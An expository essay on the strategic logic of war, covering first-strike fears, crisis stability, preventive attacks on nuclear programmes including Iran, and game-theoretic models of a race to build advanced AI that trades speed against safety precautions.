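Each increase in weapons makes peace safer under certainty, because attacking becomes less attractive, but under strategic risk, moving from light to heavier weapons destroys the peace. The heavier weapons hurt the attacker a little and the victim of a surprise attack much more, so both sides become more afraid to wait. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a direct superpower war while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their published 2010 version keeps the finding that more weapons can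 make peace either easier or harder to sustain.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and rifles assumes, in the last column, that a nuclear war ruins both sides whoever starts it. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, striking first would be worth far more than −90, and nuclear weapons would be the most frightening of all.

Unequal strength can likewise hinder or help peace. Under certainty, it can only make peace harder, since the stronger side has more to gain from attacking. It may help under strategic risk, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side will lose whether or not it strikes first, so neither gains much by preempting. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter the stronger side from trying to conquer it.

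### Making it safer to wait

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states' ability to make themselves safe without threatening others depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranks the article among the most influential on international relations of the preceding 25 years.

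The most dangerous world is one in which attacking is easier than defending and the forces used for each look alike, because other states cannot tell whether a state is arming to defend itself or to attack. If defending is easier, states can feel safe with modest forces, even if the two kinds look alike. If attacking is easier but the forces look different, peaceful states can show that they are peaceful by what they buy, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning. The safest world is one in which defending is easier and the forces look different.

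A nuclear missile that can destroy cities but not other missiles is useful mainly for retaliation. It threatens enormous harm but gives neither side a reason to attack first. Strategists therefore assess crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears war.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival struck first and 60 if it struck first itself, because the rival would retaliate with whatever missiles survived. If the government expects an attack with probability *q*, it loses 100*q* on average by waiting, so it does better to strike once *q* is above 60%. If its first strike could destroy most of the rival's missiles, and it would lose only 20 to retaliation, it would strike once *q* was above 20%. If the rival's missiles were almost sure to survive, and it would lose 95 to retaliation, it would wait until *q* was above 95%.

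So a government is safer when its *rival's* missiles can survive an attack, because the rival then has less reason to launch early out of fear. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* warned in the late 1950s that deterrence does not follow automatically from both sides having nuclear weapons. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* describes the aim as having forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Bombers parked in the open at a few known bases may be powerful in a first strike but of little use for retaliation. Submarines that the enemy can't find and missiles in widely spaced underground silos are more likely to survive an attack, so a government can wait before using them.

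Schelling pointed out that having fewer missiles is not always safer. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and each missile fired at a silo has an even chance of destroying the missile inside. An attacker that fires all its missiles leaves about 500 enemy missiles. If both sides cut their forces to 100, the same attack leaves about 50, which might be too few to deter it. Cheating also matters more at low numbers. If the attacker had hidden an extra 100 missiles, the survivors would fall from 500 to 475 with forces of 1,000, but from 50 to 25 with forces of 100. Putting several warheads on each missile makes the problem worse, because one missile can then destroy several others.

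A missile shield can protect an attacker from retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, studied this after the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. If each side is certain what the other will do, a shield on one side always makes peace harder to sustain, since its owner has less to lose by attacking. Under strategic risk, when neither side can be sure what the other will do, the shield also makes its owner less afraid of being attacked, so it could make peace easier or harder to sustain.

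Their test for peace between two sides that differ is whether the product of the two losses from breaking the peace exceeds the product of the two gains from preempting. Suppose that for each side peace is worth 10, striking first 6, a simultaneous attack 4, and waiting while the rival attacks 1. Each side loses 4 by breaking the peace and gains 3 by preempting, so peace survives because 4 × 4 is more than 3 × 3. Then one side builds a shield that adds 3 to its payoff if it attacks, whether alone or at the same time as the rival, and 4 if the rival attacks first. Assume for simplicity that the rival's payoffs don't change. The owner's gain from preempting falls from 3 to 2, but its loss from breaking the peace falls from 4 to 1. Peace now fails, because 1 × 4 is less than 2 × 3.

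The shield is more likely to be harmful if governments care about the long run. It reduces the damage from a surprise attack only once, but protects its owner in every later stage of a war the owner starts. A defensive alliance avoids this problem if the ally helps only when its partner is the victim. The ally must then be able to tell who attacked first, which may be hard during a border clash.

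Rivals can also give each other more time to check whether an attack is really coming, by giving notice of military exercises, allowing inspections and setting up direct lines between leaders. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, Schelling argued that such safeguards are part of a sound military policy, not a departure from it. A state can work on them with a potential enemy for entirely selfish reasons.

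### How often fear has started a war

Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, found very few preemptive wars, which suggests that reciprocal fear is not a common cause of war. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked in the short term. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he thought three (less than 5%) met this standard: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Counts that also include preventive wars are much higher, from about a fifth to a third of major wars since Napoleon.

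Reiter's explanation was that attacking first is politically risky, because a state that looks like the aggressor may lose allies and support at home. Israel faced this choice again on the morning of 6 October 1973, when it had a few hours' warning that Egypt and Syria would attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support, and Egypt and Syria struck first.

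Even Reiter's three cases are open to dispute. Many writers treat one of them, the outbreak of war in 1914, as the standard example of reciprocal fear. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought the powers rushed to mobilise and attack because each feared that waiting would let its enemy strike a decisive blow. But they also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted to expand. Fearon notes that the advantages of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis and competed with political reasons to wait. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, partly to keep the support of the Social Democrats.

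Fearon still considers first-strike advantages important to the outcome. Because leaders believed in them, a few steps meant to show resolve were enough to commit both sides to war. Trench warfare soon showed that the belief was largely mistaken, but leaders act on the odds they expect. If they had thought defence was stronger, more settlements would have been safe for both sides to accept, and the same steps might have been less dangerous.

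The 1967 Arab-Israeli war is one of the clearest examples of a first-strike advantage. In May, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reserves, which it could not keep mobilised for long without crippling its economy. On 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours, and Israel won the war in six days. If Israel had waited, Egypt could have struck Israel's few airfields first.

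It is less clear that Egypt was about to attack. Menachem Begin, who had been in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove an attack was coming. American intelligence had expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first. If Israeli leaders shared that confidence, the blockade and what Israel stood to lose by waiting may explain the war just as well as fear of an Egyptian attack.

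Three preemptive wars in 67 is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because most of those wars were between states whose armies took days or weeks to mobilise, which gave leaders time to find out what the other side was doing. The count is also a poor guide to how often a smaller first-strike advantage spoiled a settlement that would otherwise have held, since Reiter's criterion excludes such wars.

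False alarms illustrate the nuclear danger more closely. In the 1983 incident described earlier, the Soviet system reported only five missiles. Stanislav Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few, since a first strike makes sense only if it destroys most of the other side's weapons. Relations with the United States were very poor at the time, and less than four weeks before the alarm a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

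Leaders have more reason to believe an alarm when tension is high. In the earlier example, with a false alarm every twenty years on average, only about one alarm in fifty was real. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1%, and the rate of false alarms is the same, they should think an alarm that week is about 91% likely to be real. A government that would strike first if it thought an alarm more than 60% likely to be real would ignore one in an ordinary week but launch in the crisis. A government with a threshold of 95% would hold back both times.

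## Why a rising power's promises do not hold, and when that leads to preventive war

Preventive wars start from fears about the next few years, a much longer period than the minutes or days over which states fear a surprise attack. In 1914, for example, some German generals wanted war soon because Russia planned to finish expanding its army by 1917. The rising state usually wants to avoid such a war because it would be fighting while still weak. This raises the question of why it can't keep the peace by making concessions to its rival.

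Suppose A and B dispute a territory over two periods, and holding all of it is worth 1 per period. A war settles who holds it in both periods and costs each side 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 in the next period.

If A fights now, it gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. The most B can give A today to prevent this is the whole territory, which is worth 1. In the next period, fighting is worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B can avoid war by offering A just 0.2. Peace is then worth 1.2 to A in total, which is less than 1.5, so A attacks.

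The war gives A 1.5 and B 0.3. Both sides would do better if B handed over all of the territory today and 0.6 of it in the next period, which would give A 1.6 and B 0.4. But A knows that once B is stronger, it can keep 0.8 instead of 0.4. Even if A turned out to be the better bargainer, B would not accept less than the 0.6 it could get by fighting in the next period. A could therefore get at most 1.4 from peace, which is less than the 1.5 it gets from war.

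If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, fighting in the next period would be worth 0.6 to A. Peace could then be worth up to 1.6 to A, and B could secure it by giving A 0.9 of today's territory.

Even if B intends to keep its word, A has to consider what B, or a later government of B, will want once it has the power to demand more.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Let *M* be what the rising state could secure by fighting now, *M*′ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and *N* what the declining state could secure by fighting now. *V* is the value of everything there is to divide, and *δ* is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

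*δM*′ − *M* > *V* − (*M* + *N*).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the example, which weights both periods equally, B's value from fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while peace saves only 0.2. No promise that B would later keep can make up the difference.

Suppose instead that the dispute goes on indefinitely, that both sides are very patient, and that war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. In Powell's model, the declining state then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points, but not if the drop is smaller, because the destruction would outweigh what it gains by fighting now.

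Powell argues that the same mechanism explains preemptive war. A state that bargains today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, so waiting shifts power to the rival. This leads to essentially the same condition as the earlier model of first-strike advantages. But the same remedies may not work for both problems. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce the gain from striking first, but they can't stop a rival's economy from growing.

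The mechanism also applies to disputes over things that bring power themselves, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state may refuse a concession because it would help its rival demand more, as the Finns did when Stalin asked for their islands. Fearon showed that this problem alone doesn't cause war. If each small piece of territory brings only a little more strength, the rising state can take one piece at a time, always leaving the other side just willing to accept. War becomes a danger when one piece, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in strength. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must again be at least 25 points to guarantee war, and he doubts that many mountain passes make that much difference.

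Powell gives another case in which better information did not prevent war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly to find out. As his aims became clearer, Britain grew more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

Powell describes another reason to attack, which applies even if the rival would never become strong enough to win. Deterring a rival can cost more than a war to remove the threat. If deterrence costs 5 a year for thirty years, or 150 in total, a war that costs 100 and is certain to succeed would be cheaper. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial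 government". He never ordered an attack, and the United States paid for deterrence instead.

### When the rising state chooses to rise

In these examples, power shifts regardless of what B does, as it might if B's economy were growing faster. But a government can choose whether to build a bomb or start a secret AI project. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that this choice changes when war occurs.

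A small version of their argument can use the same numbers. A's chance of winning now stays at 0.8 in the next period unless B arms, in which case it falls to 0.3. Arming costs B 0.1. If there is no war, A holds 0.8 of the territory today, and in the next period the sides split equally what they save by not fighting. A's payoff comes first:

| | A waits | A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| B does not arm | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.5, 0.3 |
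| B arms | 1.1, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.2 |

If A can see what B is doing, it attacks when B arms and waits when B doesn't. B would get 0.2 by arming and 0.4 by holding back, so it holds back. A's threat to attack is credible, and A never has to carry it out. Peace holds here because arming would shift power enough to make A attack, whereas A would have tolerated a small shift.

Now suppose A can't see whether B is arming. If B expected A to wait, it would arm. If B expected A to attack, it wouldn't waste money on arming, and then A would have no reason to attack. In equilibrium B arms one time in five and A attacks four times in five, so 80% of A's attacks come when B isn't arming. These attacks are mistakes, but A isn't being irrational, because given what it knows, it does equally well on average by attacking or waiting.

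Making war more attractive to A doesn't reduce mistaken attacks. If attacking were worth 1.55 to A instead of 1.5, B would arm only one time in ten, and nine out of ten attacks would hit B when it was not arming. Debs and Monteiro found the same pattern in their fuller model, where the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

Their claim that war requires uncertainty holds only if A can detect the programme while there is still time to attack, B believes that A would do so, and B is able to stop. The claim gives little reason to expect peace when power is shifting because one country has a larger population or a faster-growing economy.

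### Which nuclear programmes states have attacked

Nuclear programmes are a good test because a bomb can change the balance quickly and governments usually try to hide their work on one. According to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks happened during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, so they are weak evidence about whether a nuclear programme can cause a war.

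Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled a data set of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two had a history of violent conflict, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues later reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that past conflict caused the attacks.

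The theory predicts that states will weigh the negative consequences of attacking, but the evidence for this is less consistent. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann's survey includes cases in which the consequences seem to have mattered. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but held back partly for fear of condemnation. The United States decided against attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Expected consequences may influence the final decision even if they don't stop leaders from drawing up plans, and combining attacks with plans in one data set could hide this effect.

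As with audience costs, the record omits the cases in which the threat worked best, because a government that expects others to bomb its programme may never start one.

**China, 1963–64.** President Kennedy worried deeply about a Chinese bomb. His government's options included tactical nuclear strikes and sending Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Officials feared the military consequences of an attack. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, because the United States could retaliate with far greater force.

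By Johnson's estimate, the shift in power was too small to justify a war, so his restraint fits Powell's condition. But Kennedy seems to have expected a larger shift, and he died before he had to decide. The theory explains what a government should do given an estimate of the shift, but it can't predict whose estimate will prevail.

In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. France had supplied it for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was monitoring it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

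The Osirak raid clearly removed one route to an Iraqi bomb, but whether it delayed a bomb is harder to say. Richard Betts, in "The Osirak Fallacy" (2006), argued that the raid did not end Iraq's efforts and may have accelerated them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reached a similar conclusion from Iraqi sources, finding that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack pushed Saddam to start a secret and much more determined programme. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because Washington didn't know they existed.

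Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor looks more successful, since Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have rebuilt it. Both countries had one essential facility for Israel to hit. Such a raid can be tempting even if it often fails. With the numbers in the table, restoring A's old advantage would raise its payoff by 0.5. If the raid itself lowered A's payoff by 0.1, a 20% chance of success would be enough to offset that loss. But the calculation assumes that the target neither retaliates nor starts again in secret.

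Debs and Monteiro's main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, and President George W. Bush argued against waiting for final proof, which he said could come as a nuclear explosion. American investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. They also concluded that Saddam had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran, so removing that doubt would have made him look weaker to Iran.

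The model explains the mistaken attack well but its timing less well. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002, and by March 2003 the IAEA had reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. If uncertainty had been the main cause, the United States would have had good reason to let the inspectors continue. Some officials distrusted the inspections, and others wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

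### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack and bombed three major sites. Iran had many more facilities than Iraq or Syria, some of them deep underground. The IAEA estimated that Iran had also produced about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

The strikes did serious damage. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, telling the Security Council that the agency had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, gave Congress similar written testimony in 2026. Yet by late February of that year, the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran, and President Donald Trump said the war was necessary to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

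That justification looks weak if Iran was not rebuilding its enrichment plants. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons, including that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" for its nuclear programme. This is also a preventive argument, because better defences would have made a later attack more dangerous. The former Pentagon official Simone Ledeen gives it some support in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, where she says that Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal between the two wars. But Rubio also said that the United States had to act before an Israeli attack led Iran to retaliate against American forces, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered most.

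It is uncertain how long the attacks have delayed Iran's nuclear program. Experts cited in ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for over forty years, doubts that the delay will last more than another two or three years. In Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*, he says that Iran still has the staff, the knowledge and most of the equipment it needs to rebuild. In the two-period model, a war settles the dispute for good, but a strike that delays the program by three years only postpones the dispute, so the attacker has to expect to face the same choice again.

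The attacks have also made the programme harder to monitor. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned and visited many of the facilities that the June strikes had not damaged, but they lost most of this access after the second war began. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that the agency had no information about the enriched uranium. Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. But later in the year, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant, and the agency didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

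Grossi's statement about the bombed sites is important, but it doesn't rule out work elsewhere. The strikes reduced what Iran could do at known sites, but they also left its enemies in A's position, unable to see whether B is arming. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this uncertainty makes another attack more likely even if Iran isn't arming.

### Making a rising state's promises easier to believe

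A slower shift in power gives the declining state less reason to fight. Suppose the dispute between A and B lasts six periods, and war costs each side 5% of whatever is still at stake. Fighting at once is worth 4.5 to A. If A's chance of winning will drop from 0.8 to 0.3 in the next period, the best peace that B would keep to is worth only 2.75 to A, so A prefers to fight. If the chance falls by 0.1 each period instead, the best such peace is worth 4.6, so a peaceful arrangement is possible. The margin over war is small because A still has the whole decline ahead of it.

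The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked partly in this way. It limited how much uranium Iran could keep and how far Iran could enrich it, so that producing enough material for a bomb would take about a year instead of a few months. That would have given other governments more time to notice a breach and respond.

An outside guarantee can make a promise binding. In the two-period example, B has to leave A at least 0.5 in the next period, when it could push A down to 0.2. Any penalty above 0.3 for breaking the promise would be enough, provided that the guarantor would impose it. This is difficult because the guarantor has to remain willing and able to confront B after B has become stronger.

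A state that gives up a weapon also needs protection. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Governments considering a similar bargain have reason to question what they would gain by keeping their side of it.

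Inspection addresses the uncertainty directly and need not be perfect to work. Suppose inspectors would catch B arming with probability *s* and never raise a false alarm, and A attacks only if they catch B. Arming is then worth 0.8 − 0.6*s* to B, compared with 0.4 for holding back. If the inspectors would catch B at least two-thirds of the time, B has no reason to arm and A can safely wait. If they would catch B only half the time, B would sometimes arm without being caught, and in equilibrium A would attack half the time even after a clean report.

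This works only if a clean report protects the state that let the inspectors in. Inspectors also learn where facilities are and who works in them, which could help an attacker. Iran has refused to discuss renewed inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* reports that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. The United States wants evidence before it gives up the threat, but Iran wants the threat withdrawn first. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in stages, which would limit what either side could lose at each step if the other broke its word.

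## Models of the race to build advanced AI: speed against safety

Unlike a bomb, which endangers its builder's rivals, advanced AI built in a hurry may also endanger the state or company that builds it, because a system that nobody can control would harm its makers along with everyone else. Precautions reduce that danger but take time, and a rival that skips them may finish first. Several formal models analyze this trade-off in a race to acquire a technology first, but their results differ on whether cautious rivals can stay cautious.

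### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in *AI & Society* in 2016, contains the earliest of these models. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

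A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0 to 1. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, and both know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0. The weaker team could then choose a safety level just below 0.2, win the race, and have almost a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, which is better than the 0 it gets by losing. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead in capability. It then scores 1.2, which the weaker team can't beat even with no precautions, but the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

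If each team knows only its own capability, and *µ* is 2, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team would choose 0.75, and the risk would fall to 25%. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both take full precautions. A team that cut safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but only 90% of its wins would be safe, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%.

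Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Every capability | 42% | 42% | 67% |

The first column shows the model's best-known result, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When teams know how close they are, a narrow lead forces the leader to cut corners, but a leader who is far enough ahead takes full precautions, which happens in a quarter of the races in this column. The second column shows that when there is less enmity between teams, knowing the rival's capability can reduce the risk.

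Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

### When information helps

In this model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore gives the weaker side some chance of winning. In the paper, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. Under its formula, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

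Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because cutting corners on safety then improves a team's odds of winning by more. It also determines whether openness helps. In the main simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of weak teams learning that they can't catch up outweighs the harm of close rivals learning how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues' finding is therefore a special case, and publishing how far each AI project has got could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

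The historical examples fit the model but don't test it very well. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up, but building missiles quickly isn't the same as neglecting safety.

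They also discuss the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the work had become urgent and secret. In the model, rising decisiveness explains the change, but by then the United States had also entered the war.

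### One example, three games

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is never worse than a rival's success, but many people who worry about advanced AI think it could be far worse. The effect of changing this assumption is easiest to see if each side has only two choices, caution and acceleration.

Suppose the first side to build advanced AI gets 10 and the second gets 2. With equal efforts, each side wins half the time, and a side that accelerates alone wins 80% of the time. If an accelerated project wins, both sides lose *K*, the average harm from its neglect of safety. *K* is 5 whether there is a 10% chance of a disaster that does 50 units of harm to each side or a 1% chance of one that does 500.

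The average payoffs are:

- If both are cautious, each gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- If both accelerate, each gets 6 − *K*.
- A side that accelerates alone gets 0.8 × (10 − *K*) + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 − 0.8*K*.
- Its cautious rival gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (2 − *K*) = 3.6 − 0.8*K*.

| A side's payoff | *K* = 2 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, rival cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates, rival cautious | 6.8 | 4.4 | −3.6 |
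| Cautious, rival accelerates | 2 | −0.4 | −8.4 |
| Accelerates, rival accelerates | 4 | 1 | −9 |

When *K* is 2, each side does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (6.8 rather than 6) or accelerates (4 rather than 2). Both sides therefore accelerate and get 4, although both would have got 6 by being cautious, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When *K* is 5, each side prefers to be cautious if its rival is cautious (a payoff of 6 against 4.4) and to accelerate if its rival accelerates (1 against −0.4), so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The game is a stag hunt, like the earlier one in which each government attacked only if it expected to be attacked.

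When *K* is 15, caution dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does (6 against −3.6, and −8.4 against −9).

The game changes when *K* reaches 3 and again when it reaches 12. Between those values, each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be cautious. If *K* is 4, a side should be cautious only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is at least two-thirds. If *K* is 11, a probability of 3% is enough.

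So people who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the game if they disagree about *K*. The published models also differ in how they define caution and in whether joining a rival's race makes a disaster more likely.

### The RAND models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated strategy. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. If either country accelerates, both suffer the resulting harm, even if the cautious country wins the race.

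With the numbers above, a country that accelerates alone would then get 8.4 − *K*, so it gains by accelerating against a cautious rival only if *K* is below 2.4. Against an accelerating rival, a country gets 3.6 − *K* from caution and 6 − *K* from accelerating, so accelerating is better whatever the value of *K*. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *K* is below 2.4 and a stag hunt when it is higher. Caution never dominates, because once the rival has accelerated, a cautious country suffers the same harm and also falls behind.

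This assumption fits dangers that come from the race itself, such as a military crisis between the two countries. It fits loss of control over the finished system less well, because a cautious winner would have built it with more care. For that danger, the model understates the reasons to stay cautious.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one version, each country stays cautious until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. Suppose *K* is 2, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the profits made along the way are the same for both strategies. A country that accelerates first gets 8.4 − 2 = 6.4 if AGI arrives in that round, and 6 − 2 = 4 if it arrives later. On average it gets 4.24, compared with 6 if both countries stay cautious.

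In this simplified case, the truce holds if *K* is more than 2.4 times the chance that AGI arrives before the other side can respond. Restraint can therefore last even when a single round would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as each side can quickly detect cheating. Profits earned before AGI arrives could make the truce easier or harder to keep. They make it harder if faster development increases them, as it may for companies selling each new model.

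*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, adds sabotage and reaches a bleaker result. The American and Chinese economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but in the simplest version of Root's model the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other.

In the example above, suppose both sides are cautious, and either can give up 0.5 of its payoff to sabotage the other and raise its own chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The better odds are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the 0.5 given up, so each side has an incentive to sabotage. If both do it, the odds are even again and each gets 5.5 instead of 6. A higher *K* doesn't remove this incentive, because neither side is accelerating.

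Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and powerful new weapons that AI breakthroughs might produce, and finds that each makes competition worse. His finding on repeated play seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition can support restraint. The two findings may be compatible, because a breakthrough weapon or a first strike could leave the cheated side unable to retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation becomes possible under some conditions.

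### A pause out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state either pauses and takes no risk, or races and has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

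Their formulas give much the same pattern as the example. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with little technological uncertainty, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Above that, mutual pausing is also an equilibrium, and above about 8.9 pausing dominates. In the example's units, these thresholds are close to 3 and 12.

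A smaller advantage for the winner and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make pausing more attractive. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

However, states would give up more by pausing in reality than they do in the model. If both states pause in the model, one of them still safely wins the whole prize. A real moratorium would at least delay the benefits, and some governments might be unwilling to wait.

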